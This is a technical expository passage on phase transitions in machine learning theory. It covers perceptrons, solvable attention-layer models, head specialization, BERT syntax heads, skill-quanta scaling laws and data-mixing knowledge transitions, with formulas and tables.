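The error can also jump in models whose output varies smoothly instead of being only +1 or −1. In a soft committee machine, each hidden unit responds smoothly and the output is the sum of their responses. The hidden units are interchangeable at first, and later each one specializes in a different unit of the teacher. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* applies the same high-temperature method and finds that specialization begins continuously with two hidden units, which puts a kink in the error, and abruptly with three or more. In *The Cavity Approach to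 Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons*, Luo and Wong found in both theory and simulations that even a single-layer perceptron with a smooth output can have a transition from poor to good generalization if its examples are noisy.

A network's error can also jump more than once. Kinzel describes a committee of three perceptrons with binary weights that decides by majority vote and learns from a single teacher perceptron. The error first declines gradually, while all three members have the same overlap with the teacher. Then one member suddenly matches the teacher perfectly, and the error drops. With more data a second member does the same, and the error drops to zero, because two correct votes are enough for a majority.

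### A periodic readout

*Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single layer and continuous weights, and changes only the readout, the rule that turns the weighted sum h into an answer. The answer is the sign of sin(λh), where λ is a frequency. It alternates between +1 and −1 as h grows, so the inputs fall into parallel stripes with alternating labels. At very low frequencies, this is the ordinary perceptron. The model comes from quantum computing, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, and the jump in the error comes from the periodic readout alone.

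The student's overlap with the teacher grows smoothly when λ is below about 1.944 and jumps when λ is above it. At λ = 3, the overlap jumps from 0.006 to 0.968 at 3.21 examples per weight, and the error drops from 0.49999 to 0.19. Before the jump, the student fits all its training examples, but its error on new ones is close to chance. As with the parity machine, and for a similar reason, a small overlap hardly reduces the error: the student's agreements and disagreements with the teacher cancel unless their stripes nearly line up.

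The model also has an extreme hard phase. The number of examples per weight needed to determine the teacher grows only logarithmically with λ, but the metastable state lasts until about 0.409·e^(λ²)/λ⁴ examples per weight. At λ = 5, the transition occurs at about 4.4 examples per weight and the metastable state ends at about 47 million. Between these two points, a message-passing algorithm that starts without information about the teacher stays close to chance. These results rest on the replica method and have not been proved for this model.

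### Training the same perceptron differently

Li and colleagues removed the jump from the binary perceptron by changing how it learns. They trained a probability distribution for each weight instead of searching among weights of +1 and −1. The distribution's average can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and gradient descent can adjust it gradually. After training, they rounded each average to +1 or −1 to get a binary perceptron.

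With this method, the error falls continuously and reaches zero at about 1.7 examples per weight. Training takes longest near that point, as expected at a second-order transition. Theory and simulations with up to 3,000 weights agree on the general shape of the curve, but not on every value.

The metastable state is gone, but the student does not reach perfection with less data. Direct training would leave the metastable state no later than 1.492 examples per weight, and 1.245 are enough to determine the answer. Both cases use the same kind of teacher, examples and final binary weights, so whether the error jumps depends on the training method as well as the task.

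### Changing the score cannot remove the jump

In the high-temperature model, the overlap R itself jumps from 0.58 to 1, so every score that is a continuous and strictly increasing function of R must jump too. The share of correct weights, a very generous form of partial credit, jumps from 79% to 100%. Accuracy on new examples jumps from 70% to 100%. The pass rate on a test that requires ten correct answers in a row jumps from 3% to 100%, so strict scoring enlarges a jump that is already there.

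A scoring rule can still add its own jump to this model. If a student passes when its accuracy on a very large test is at least 60%, the result changes from fail to pass at α ≈ 0.95. At that point R is rising smoothly through 0.31, and the partly learned state still has the lowest free energy. The real transition at α = 1.696 doesn't change the result, because the student has already passed.

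## Do solved models of attention have genuine transitions?

Transformers pass information between tokens through an operation called attention, which perceptrons and parity machines lack. Theorists have solved several models of a single attention layer, and at least three of them have genuine transitions as the training set grows. Some of these transitions produce only a kink in the test loss, not a jump like the binary perceptron's.

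An attention layer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and outputs weighted averages of these vectors. The weights depend on the tokens themselves. In a simplified form that Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, analyze, the layer has a trainable vector q, and token number k gets the weight

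e^(x_k·q) / (e^(x₁·q) + e^(x₂·q) + … + e^(x_L·q))

where L is the length of the sequence and x_k·q is the token's score. This function, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If q is zero, all tokens count equally. If q points in a direction that marks the relevant tokens, those tokens dominate the average. In a full transformer, every position has its own set of weights, and most layers have several heads, each of which computes its weights separately.

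### Attending by position or by content

An attention layer can choose which words to combine by their place in the sentence or by their meaning. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, study a layer that can do either. Each sentence has two tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. A teacher mixes the two tokens using the table of attention weights

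(1 − ω)·C + ω·A

The weights in C depend on how the tokens line up with a hidden direction, while the weights in A are fixed. In the main example, each position gives a weight of 0.6 to its own token and 0.4 to the other. ω sets how much of the task is positional.

The student works like the content-based part of the teacher, with a trainable direction Q in place of the hidden one. It also adds a fixed vector to each token to mark its position, and the vectors for the two positions are exact opposites. If Q lines up with these vectors, each token tends to score high with itself and low with the other, whatever the tokens contain. The student can therefore imitate either part of the teacher, but Q is the only direction it has for doing so.

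The order parameter θ is the overlap between Q and the teacher's hidden direction, and the order parameter m is the overlap between Q and the positional vectors. The control parameter is the sample complexity α, the number of training sentences divided by d.

In the large-size limit, the training loss has two minima: a positional one, where m is positive and θ is zero, and a semantic one, where θ is positive and m is zero. The positional minimum has the lower loss up to a critical sample complexity α_c, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above it. Both order parameters of the best solution therefore jump at α_c, as in a first-order transition, and the test error drops noticeably. Raising ω raises α_c, because the content-based part of the teacher becomes harder to detect.

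Cui and colleagues also trained a table of four weights, which can mix the tokens only by position. Because it has so few parameters, it learns the best positional mix exactly in the large-size limit. In the main example, the attention layer does worse than this table below α_c, probably because its scores still depend on the random content of the tokens. The layer overtakes the table only at a second value of α, which was at or above α_c in every setting they tried. A researcher who used that crossing to locate the new ability could therefore place it at too high an α.

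The transition concerns the lowest minimum, which training may not find. Gradient descent with d = 1,000 agreed well with the theory, but Cui and colleagues started it either at the positional vectors or at the teacher's hidden direction, which would not be available in real training. From random starting weights, it could end up in either minimum or get stuck in a different one. A network trained in the usual way might therefore switch late or not at all, like a perceptron in a metastable state.

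### How a copy head appears

Language models often continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, they predict "B" after "A B … A". The first layer of the circuit that does this, called an induction head, has to copy information from each token to the next position. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) isolates this copying step. The input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, and a layer with one head has to output the preceding token at every position. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, P.

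Apart from constant factors, they describe the attention pattern as

u·(equal weight on all positions) + c·(all weight on the preceding position)

so the order parameters are u, for uniform attention, and c, for copying. Each pattern has a probability proportional to e^(−S), where S combines the error on the training data with the cost of the weights needed to produce the pattern. S plays the same role as the perceptron's free energy, so its lowest point determines what the layer learns.

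Lavie and colleagues first treat linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, without the softmax. With very little data, the lowest point of S is at u = 0 and c = 0, so the layer ignores its input. Along the u direction, S is approximately

S ≈ (r/2)·u² + (w/4)·u⁴

where w is positive and r falls as P grows. As long as r is positive, the minimum is at u = 0. Once r is negative, the minimum is at u = ±√(−r/w), which grows continuously from zero. This is a second-order transition. Above it, the layer averages over the whole sequence, so it can tell which tokens are common but not which one came last.

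Their formula puts this transition at about 23 sequences. That fits their measurements, in which the attention patterns depart from zero at about 20 sequences, although their summary of the experiments says about 100.

Copying becomes favorable at around 320 sequences, but this change is only a crossover. Lavie and colleagues explain why with a toy model:

S = (r₁/2)·u² + (r₂/2)·c² − J·u·c + fourth powers of u and c

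If J were zero, u could have a transition when r₁ changed sign, and c could have a later one when r₂ did. If J is not zero, a nonzero u immediately pushes c away from zero, to about J·u/r₂. Copying therefore starts at the same point as uniform attention, though very weakly. When r₂ later approaches zero, c rises steeply, but its curve has no second kink because c is already nonzero. The loss falls quickly at first, reaches a plateau and then falls again more slowly, and only the first fall contains a transition.

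### Why softmax attention jumps

With softmax attention, the weights always add up to 1, so equal attention is the default and costs nothing. This leaves only the copying order parameter. Let s be the amount by which the preceding token's score exceeds the scores of the others. Its weight is then e^s times that of any other token. The other L − 1 tokens are random and act as noise, so the output can explain at most a share

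g(s) = e^(2s) / (e^(2s) + L − 1)

of the variation in the target. The cost of the weights grows as s². If we leave out a term for noise in the output, S is proportional to

s² − b·g(s)

where b is proportional to the number of training sequences.

When L = 100, a slight preference for one token has little effect because most of the attention still goes to the other 99, so the explained share g is only 0.07 at s = 1. It then climbs steeply to 0.80 at s = 3. This gives S two minima when b is between about 9 and 19. They are equally deep at b ≈ 10.6, where the best value of s jumps from 0.14 to 2.52. At the jump, the preceding token's share of the attention rises from 1.1% to 11%, and the explained share rises from 1% to 61%. The transition is first-order, and the loss jumps too.

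In the full theory, this happens at about 300 sequences in the main example. For long sequences, the number of examples needed grows as L·(ln L)². Linear attention needs a number that grows as L^(3/2)·V^(1/2) to cross over to copying, so softmax attention can learn to copy from less data even though it learns all at once.

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained with Adam and on networks sampled from the probability law e^(−S) with noisy gradient descent. They used ten networks at each training-set size, up to 800 sequences. The softmax networks' loss dropped abruptly near 300 sequences, and the drop moved as predicted when L and V changed. The linear networks also followed the predicted curves for u and c, but only after the researchers excluded runs that got stuck in worse minima. Between 300 and 600 sequences, where attention changes from uniform to copying, the noisy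 samples contained some attention patterns that the two-parameter description does not cover.

All the softmax runs reached the best minimum. This is a little surprising, because a first-order transition normally has metastable states where some runs would get stuck. But the training-set sizes closest to the transition were 250, 275, 300 and 400, so a short delay could have gone unnoticed.

The theory assumes an extremely wide network. It also replaces the training set with an average over all possible sequences, which is accurate only when the assumed noise in the labels is large compared with the network's error. Within these limits, the softmax alone determines whether copying appears through a jump or a crossover, since the task is the same in both cases. Lavie and colleagues infer that copying in softmax attention would appear without warning.

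### Heads that differ and heads that specialize

Researchers often find that different heads in a trained transformer do different jobs. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, ask how much data this specialization requires. In their task, one token at a random position in each sequence carries a signal, and the others are pure noise. The attention layer has to output the token with the signal. Each head has a trainable vector that determines its attention scores, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. The control parameter is α, the number of sequences divided by the dimension D of the tokens.

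The test error is half the sum of the squared differences between the ideal attention weights (1 for the relevant token and 0 for the rest) and the heads' average weights. A layer that spreads its attention equally over ten tokens therefore has an error of 0.45.

The signal is a combination of hidden directions, called features. The first version of the model has two features and two heads. The first feature is the same in every sequence, while the second has a random sign, positive in half of the signals and negative in the rest. A head aligned with the first feature can help in every sequence, but a head aligned with the second finds the relevant token when the sign is positive and directs attention away from it when the sign is negative. To use the second feature in every sequence, the layer needs two heads with opposite alignments.

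The order parameters are the overlaps of each head with each feature and the overlaps between the heads, which also give the distance between them. The model has three phases:

| Phase | Overlaps with the constant feature | Overlaps with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equal and positive | both zero | zero |
| Symmetry-broken | equal and positive | both zero | positive |
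| Specialized | equal and positive | opposite signs | positive |

Swapping the two heads never changes the loss, and in the symmetric phase the heads are identical. More data improves their alignment with the constant feature, so the test error can fall before the heads specialize. At a critical value of α, the heads start to differ along the flipping feature. Their overlaps with it grow continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order, and the test error has a kink there.

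The symmetry-broken phase appears only when the penalty on large weights is weak. Two different attention patterns can together fit accidents of the training sample that a single pattern cannot, so the heads move apart in directions unrelated to either feature. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help recover the flipping feature. It can even delay specialization, so that the layer needs more data to learn the feature than it would with a somewhat stronger penalty. Someone who compared only the attention patterns might conclude that the heads had learned different jobs, but their overlaps with the features would show that they had not.

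Catteau and colleagues checked these predictions by training layers with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions from random starting weights. The trained layers matched the predicted overlaps and errors even when any accidental initial overlap with the features was removed. In Cui and colleagues' model, however, training from random weights did not reliably find the best solution. This fits the earlier teacher-student models, where random starting weights were a problem at first-order transitions but not at second-order ones.

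### From the strongest feature to the weakest

In the second version of the model, every feature has a random weight with mean zero, and the feature's strength ν is the variance of that weight. There is no constant feature, so the layer cannot find the relevant token until some heads specialize. At first, more data raises the test error because the layer fits chance patterns in the sample.

After that, the layer learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The main example has four heads and two features, with strengths of 5 and 4. Both features start at zero overlap. The layer learns the stronger feature at the first transition and the weaker one at the second. Both transitions are second-order, and the test error has a kink at each.

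Neural networks are known to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and researchers usually attribute this to the path that training takes. In this model, the same order appears in the best solutions for different amounts of data, which don't depend on the training path. It also holds for the best possible method of finding the token, which can detect a feature once α exceeds 1/ν², or 0.04 for the stronger feature and 0.0625 for the weaker one. The attention layer needs more data than this to detect either feature.

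These results depend on the replica method and a further assumption called replica symmetry. The method involves imagining several copies of the student, all trained on the same data. Replica symmetry means that every pair of copies is equally similar, which can fail if the good solutions split into many separate groups. Theorists have proved that the assumption holds for many problems whose loss has a single valley, but the attention layer's loss has several. The agreement with simulations supports the assumption, but Catteau and colleagues warn that it needs particular scrutiny when the penalty is weak, which is where the symmetry-broken phase occurs.

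Cui and colleagues' results have a similar status. Their main derivation assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges, and their alternative derivation uses the replica method. Lavie and colleagues average over all possible sequences instead, so their results do not depend on replica symmetry.

### What a kink looks like

A short calculation gives the shape of the test error near one of these second-order transitions. Let m be the heads' overlap with the strongest feature, and suppose that the weight penalty λ and the sample complexity α are both large. The layer then stops fitting noise, and near m = 0 its error on new data is

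E(m) = E₀ − (C/2)·m² + (B/4)·m⁴

where C measures how much a small overlap reduces the error. Catteau and colleagues use only the C term, which is enough to locate the transition. The fourth-order term, with B positive, adds the shape of the curve just beyond it.

Training minimizes α·E(m) + (λ/2)·m². The minimum stays at m = 0 as long as αC is less than λ, so the critical sample complexity is

α_c = λ/C

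Above it, the minimum is at m² = (C/B)·(1 − α_c/α). Putting this into the formula for the error gives

E = E₀ − (C²/4B)·(1 − (α_c/α)²)

The error is flat up to α_c and then starts to fall at a finite rate. With 1% more data than the critical amount, the layer achieves 2% of the total improvement possible under the formula. With 10% more it achieves 17%, and with twice the critical amount it achieves 75%.

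On a plot with only a few dataset sizes, this would look like a gradual decline, and a little noise would hide the kink. So a loss curve without a jump does not rule out a genuine transition. As in the linear model of grokking, a strict scoring rule could also turn the kink into a steep rise in the score. A researcher who then saw the loss fall continuously might attribute the whole rise to the metric, even though the network had begun to learn a new feature at a definite point.

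### From the amount of data to training time

Most reports of sudden learning describe a single network during training, whereas the models above compare networks trained on different amounts of data. Catteau and colleagues derive a link between these two settings. They model online learning, in which every training step uses new sequences, as an idealized continuous descent on the error E, without a penalty. The weights start at random values of typical size η.

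When the overlap m is small, it grows at a rate of C·m, so

m(τ) = m(0)·e^(Cτ)

where τ is the training time. The initial overlap comes from chance and is about η/√D. The time to reach a fixed small overlap is therefore about ln(√D/η)/C. In the limit of many dimensions and then of tiny starting weights, this gives

(specialization time) / ln(√D/η) = α_c/λ = 1/C

The part with α_c also holds only in the limit of a large penalty. The same number C appears on both sides because both transitions start from the same instability at m = 0. With a fixed data set, the feature has to be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. Online learning has no penalty, but the overlap has to grow from near zero.

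Catteau and colleagues checked the relation with a single feature, 5,000 dimensions, a penalty of 3 and starting weights of size 0.001. After rescaling, specialization occurred at about the same value in both cases, close to the predicted 1/C.

The relation matches the positions of the two changes but not their shapes. During the exponential phase, the overlap always takes a time of 2.3/C to grow tenfold. The wait before the overlap becomes visible grows with ln(√D/η), and is about 11/C in the example. As the starting weights get smaller, the rise takes up a smaller fraction of the total time, so it approaches a step on the rescaled time axis. The same feature can therefore produce a sudden drop in the loss during training but only a kink when we vary the amount of data.

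Catteau and colleagues expect the two rescaled values to differ with a weaker penalty or ordinary training steps, although the mechanism should be the same. They also note that some sudden changes may come purely from the training process, in which case varying the amount of data would reveal no matching transition.

### Syntax heads in BERT

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Catteau and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. Earlier work had found that some BERT heads come to link grammatically related words during a sharp drop in the loss. Their model had four layers with eight heads each. They trained it from scratch on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, with five runs at each size, and kept the checkpoint from each run that had the lowest loss on separate validation text.

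They measured specialization on 1,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. The score is the share of words for which the best single head puts its largest weight on the parent. As the training set grew, this score rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, and the loss curves also changed abruptly. With small training sets, the model started to overfit early and never developed heads that attend to the parent, whereas these heads appeared suddenly during training when the set was large.

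The score is all-or-nothing for each word. This could make the rise look steeper than the underlying change in attention, but it can't explain the change in the validation loss.

The experiment did not reproduce the step-by-step order of the solved model, since heads for the four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. Catteau and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, where they trained a transformer on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. As the dataset grew, the trained networks used more of these groups, starting with the most important.

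Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on finite networks alone cannot establish a phase transition, but they think the BERT results "strongly suggest" one. That wording seems a little too strong. They used only one model size, so they could not test whether the rise gets sharper in larger systems. The critical dataset size also depended on the learning rate, because they stopped training early rather than training to a minimum of a penalized loss. They propose repeating the experiment with such a loss and with models of several sizes.

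## How can single skills appear suddenly while the total loss falls smoothly?

Averaging over abilities can hide a jump, just as averaging over training runs can. A language model's loss on general text reflects many abilities, from closing a bracket to adding two numbers, and each may appear suddenly at its own time.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, and that the network has either learned a given quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and the share of the text that needs the k-th quantum follows a power law:

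p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

In the simplest version, each token needs only one quantum, and learning it lowers the token's loss by a fixed amount. After the first n quanta, the loss that remains above the floor is proportional to

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ constant · n^(−α)

Each new quantum lowers the loss by a step, but the k-th step removes only about α/k of the remaining excess loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 as model size grew in Pythia, a family of open language models. With α = 0.083, the tenth quantum removes 0.8% of the remaining excess loss and the thousandth 0.008%, which is too small to see on a plot.

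They also built a task with this structure, called multitask sparse parity. Each input names one of 500 subtasks and contains 100 random bits. The correct answer depends on whether an odd number of the three bits assigned to that subtask are ones. Some subtasks come up far more often than others. When they trained a network with one hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the total loss followed a power law.

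The evidence from Pythia was weaker. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if predicting most tokens requires many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the drops could have been noise. They thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also did not derive the sudden drops from how networks train.

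### Two weights per skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced that assumption with a training process they could solve. They used the same parity task, with answers of +S or −S. For each skill k, they define a function g_k that equals the correct parity, +1 or −1, on inputs from subtask k and zero on all other inputs. No two of these functions are nonzero on the same input, which makes them orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero. The model is

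f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + a₃b₃g₃ + …

with two trainable weights, a_k and b_k, for each skill. Their product R_k is the skill's strength. It serves as an order parameter for that skill, with R_k = 0 if the model has learned nothing and R_k = S if it is perfect. The total loss is a sum over skills:

L = ½·p₁(S − R₁)² + ½·p₂(S − R₂)² + …

where p_k is again the frequency of skill k. Because each term contains only one skill's weights, training on one skill does not affect the others.

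Gradient descent changes a_k at a rate proportional to b_k, and b_k at a rate proportional to a_k. If the two weights start out equal, the strength obeys

dR_k/dt = 2η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k)

where η is the learning rate. While R_k is tiny, the factor R_k keeps growth slow. As the strength grows, it speeds up its own growth, until the factor S − R_k brings it to a halt. The solution is a logistic curve, the S-shape that also describes a population growing toward a limit:

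R_k(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1)·e^(−2ηp_kSt))

R₀ is the strength at the start of training.

The product of two weights creates the flat stretch. With a single weight per skill, the strength would grow at a rate of ηp_k(S − R_k), which is fastest at the beginning. Nam and colleagues use the product as a minimal stand-in for the layers of a neural network, where each layer's updates also depend on the weights in the others.

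### When a skill appears, and how long it takes

Setting R_k to half of S gives the midpoint of the rise:

t_mid = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2ηp_kS)

The strength goes from 10% to 90% of S in a time of

t₉₀ − t₁₀ = 2·ln 9 / (2ηp_kS) ≈ 4.39 / (2ηp_kS)

Both times are inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer appears ten times later and also takes ten times longer to rise. Dividing one by the other gives

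(t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t_mid ≈ 4.39 / ln(S/R₀ − 1)

The frequency and the learning rate cancel, leaving only the ratio of the target strength to the initial strength. If R₀ is a hundredth of S, the rise takes 96% as long as the wait for its midpoint, which hardly counts as sudden. If R₀ is a millionth of S, the rise takes 32% as long. For the figure to be 1%, R₀ would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹¹ times S. As with the attention heads in online learning, the rise becomes a step only when time is measured relative to the wait, in the limit where R₀ goes to zero.

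The table shows several skills for α = 0.6 and R₀ = 10⁻⁶ S, assuming an unlimited supply of ever rarer skills. Times are given as multiples of the first skill's midpoint.

| Skill k | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Share of the remaining loss it removes | Skills between 10% and 90% at its midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 44% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 26% | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 11% | 1 |
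| 10 | 33 | 46 | 6% | 2 |
| 100 | 1,333 | 1,837 | 0.6% | 20 |

The first few skills produce visible steps in the total loss. Later skills each affect the total less, and the periods in which they are learned overlap, so the steps blur into a smooth curve. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this blurring in a network trained on 64 parity tasks of different frequencies. The drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task.

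### From skills to power laws

The loss on skill k depends on time only through p_k·t, so we can write it as h(t/k^(α+1)), where h is some falling curve. With many skills, the total loss is approximately an integral over k:

L(t) ∝ ∫ k^(−(α+1)) · h(t/k^(α+1)) dk

Substituting k = u·t^(1/(α+1)) moves the time out of the integral and leaves

L(t) ∝ t^(−α/(α+1))

If h falls quickly enough, its shape affects only the constant in front of the power law. Perfect steps, logistic curves and the exponential decay in the model with one weight per skill all give the same exponent. A power law in the total loss is therefore not evidence for or against skills appearing suddenly.

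Nam and colleagues derive similar laws for other resources, with rigorous error bounds. Because the skill functions are built into the model, it can learn a skill from a single example if it trains for long enough. Skill k is missing from a training set of D examples with probability (1 − p_k)^D, so the model learns roughly the skills with p_k above 1/D. If the model contains only the N most frequent skill functions, it learns exactly those. They define compute as training time multiplied by N, and the best use of it is to train just long enough to learn all N skills.

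| Limiting resource | How the loss falls | Exponent at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time T | T^(−α/(α+1)) | 0.375 |
| Number of examples D | D^(−α/(α+1)) | 0.375 |
| Number of skill functions N | N^(−α) | 0.6 |
| Compute C = T·N | C^(−α/(α+2)) | 0.23 |

The quanta model has the same exponents for time, data and size. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training time. That paper proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, and the two exponents are equal. Other theories don't assume separate skills or a power law in their frequencies. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies networks that store many more features than they have dimensions, and finds that the loss is close to a power law in the number of dimensions,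 whatever the frequencies of the features.

### Five skills in a trained network

Real networks have to discover the skill functions themselves. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one adjustable constant per resource to their model and fitted these constants to a two-layer network that learned a single skill. They then used the same constants to predict how a network would learn five skills at once, with α = 0.6.

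For training time, the constant is a slowdown factor. The network learned its one skill about 22 times as slowly as the model with built-in skill functions. With that factor fixed, the logistic formula predicted when each of the five skills would appear. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because it builds a parity function out of several hidden neurons, which develop at different speeds.

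For data, the constant is the number of examples needed to learn a skill, which Nam and colleagues put at 800. The most frequent of the five skills makes up 59% of the data, so the network should master it with about 1,350 training examples in total. The rarest makes up 4.5% and should need about 17,700. The measured curves roughly followed the predictions but were more abrupt when a skill had very few examples. Nam and colleagues suspect that the network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the more frequent ones.

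For size, the constant is four hidden neurons per skill. The results for size varied the most between runs, because the network sometimes used neurons for a rare skill before it had learned a more common one.

The five skills are the same parity problem on different bits and otherwise differ only in frequency. The test therefore mainly confirms that frequency determines how fast each skill is learned and that the skills hardly interfere with one another, even though nothing in an ordinary network forces them to stay separate. A transformer trained on five such skills also followed the predicted order, with the k-th skill appearing at a time proportional to k^(α+1).

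The order in which skills are learned may be less simple in language. Minniti and colleagues argue that it depends on how often a skill is useful divided by how hard it is to learn, given what the network already knows. In their experiments, changing only the relative frequencies of simple and composite tasks could reverse the order in which a network learned them.

### Does the rise become a jump?

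In Nam and colleagues' model, whether a skill appears suddenly depends on which control parameter is varied. Over training time, each skill's strength follows a smooth logistic curve, and adding more skills doesn't make it any steeper. The curve approaches a jump only as the skill's initial strength goes to zero, and it does so very slowly. If the initial strength shrank in inverse proportion to the network's width, going from a thousand neurons to a million would only shorten the rise from 64% to 32% of the wait. An experimenter who compared a few widths could easily mistake this slow sharpening for a crossover.

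The amount of data gives a clearer transition. In the version of the model that needs D_c examples per skill, the loss on skill k after long training is

L_k = ½·S²·(1 − d_k/D_c) for d_k < D_c, and 0 otherwise

where d_k is the number of training examples of that skill. The loss falls in a straight line and has a kink where it reaches zero. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for the final loss in the linear model of grokking, with D_c in place of the dimension. The kink is a loss transition in the limit of large D_c. At D_c = 800, d_k is a whole number that varies by chance from one training set to the next, which rounds the kink off.

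A related model has true jumps during training. Ren, Nichani and colleagues study a two-layer student network that learns from a two-layer teacher, with no built-in skill functions (*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, 2025). Each hidden neuron of the teacher responds to one direction in the input and counts as a skill. The student's neurons start in random directions, so their overlap m with any one teacher direction is about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

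The teacher's neurons give the student almost no signal while the overlap m is small. In the simplest case, m grows at a rate proportional to m³, whereas in a logistic curve its early growth is proportional to m. The wait is then proportional to 1/m² for the starting value of m, or about d, while the final rise takes roughly the same time in any dimension. The rise therefore shrinks relative to the wait about as fast as 1/d, which is much faster than the one over a logarithm of the logistic case. Ren and colleagues prove that each direction has its own transition time. The student has made almost no progress on a direction shortly before that time and has learned it almost perfectly shortly after, and the interval between the two becomes a vanishing fraction of the wait as d grows.

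They also prove that the total loss lies between two nearby staircases, with one step per direction. If the strengths of the teacher's neurons follow a power law, so does the staircase, but its early steps never disappear. If the p-th neuron's strength is proportional to 1/p, the first direction alone accounts for about 61% of the initial loss. The total looks smooth only later, when many small steps lie close together.

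### Limited capacity as a knapsack

So far, the skills have competed only through the assumption that a small model learns the most frequent ones. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the quanta model to several kinds of text by treating training as a problem of dividing limited capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) solves such a problem for a training set that mixes isolated facts with ordinary web text.

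They measure a model's capacity M in bits, as the amount of information about the data that it can hold. The facts contain H bits in total, and each fact appears in the mixture with the same frequency f. Storing one more bit about the facts therefore lowers the total loss by f, however many bits the model has stored already. Web text is different, because its loss follows a scaling law. If web text makes up a share 1 − r of the mixture and the model has already spent w bits on it, the next bit lowers the total loss by

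(1 − r)·A·α·w^(−α−1)

where A and α are the constants of the scaling law for web text. This value is large at first and falls as w grows.

The best strategy is the one for packing a knapsack with goods that can be divided: always take whatever is worth most per unit of space. A small model should spend everything on web text. The facts become worth learning only when the value of another bit of web text has fallen to f, which happens at a capacity of

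M₀ = ((1 − r)·A·α / f)^(1/(α+1))

Gu and colleagues prove that an ideal learner with capacity below M₀ does no better than guessing on the facts, even if it has room for all of them. With capacity above M₀ + H, it learns them perfectly. Gu and colleagues call this change a phase transition.

### A steep slope, not a jump

The theorem does not cover capacities between M₀ and M₀ + H, but the same reasoning settles what happens there. Another bit of web text is now worth slightly less than f, so all additional capacity goes to the facts, and the stored share is

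(M − M₀) / H

This share starts continuously from zero and rises in a straight line to 1. It has a kink at each end and no jump anywhere. How sudden it looks depends on the size of H compared with M₀:

| Capacity M | Share stored if H = 0.05·M₀ | Share stored if H = M₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90·M₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00·M₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01·M₀ | 20% | 1% |
| 1.05·M₀ | 100% | 5% |
| 1.50·M₀ | 100% | 50% |
| 2.00·M₀ | 100% | 100% |

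An ideal learner can't make a sudden jump as its size grows, even if the loss on web text doesn't follow a power law. Gu and colleagues prove that the best achievable loss is always a convex function of capacity, so each additional bit lowers the loss by no more than the one before. With one more bit of capacity, the learner therefore never needs to move bits from one kind of text to the other, and it gains at most one bit of facts.

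They also write that the best allocation can change discontinuously, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes it as shifting abruptly. A true discontinuity requires varying the mixing ratio r instead of the size, and a web-text loss that falls in a straight line over some range of capacity, which a power law never does. At one exact value of r, every way of dividing that range would be equally good, and the best division would jump as r passed that value.

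The loss on the facts has a kink at M₀, but the total loss does not. Another bit of capacity lowers the total loss by almost exactly f just below M₀ and by f just above it, so the slope of the total loss is the same on both sides and only its curvature changes. The loss on web text stops falling at M₀ and starts falling again only when the model has stored all the facts. An ideal learner would therefore start to acquire an entire body of knowledge at a definite size, with almost no visible change in how the total loss falls.

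### Biographies in Pythia models

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They trained Pythia models of various sizes on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages. They scored each model by the share of attributes it reproduced exactly when given the person's name.

With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, they compared models from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy stayed near zero up to some size and then quickly rose above 60%. The threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture. They also kept the size at 70 million weights and varied the share of biographies, with three training runs for each value:

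| Share of biographies in the mixture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

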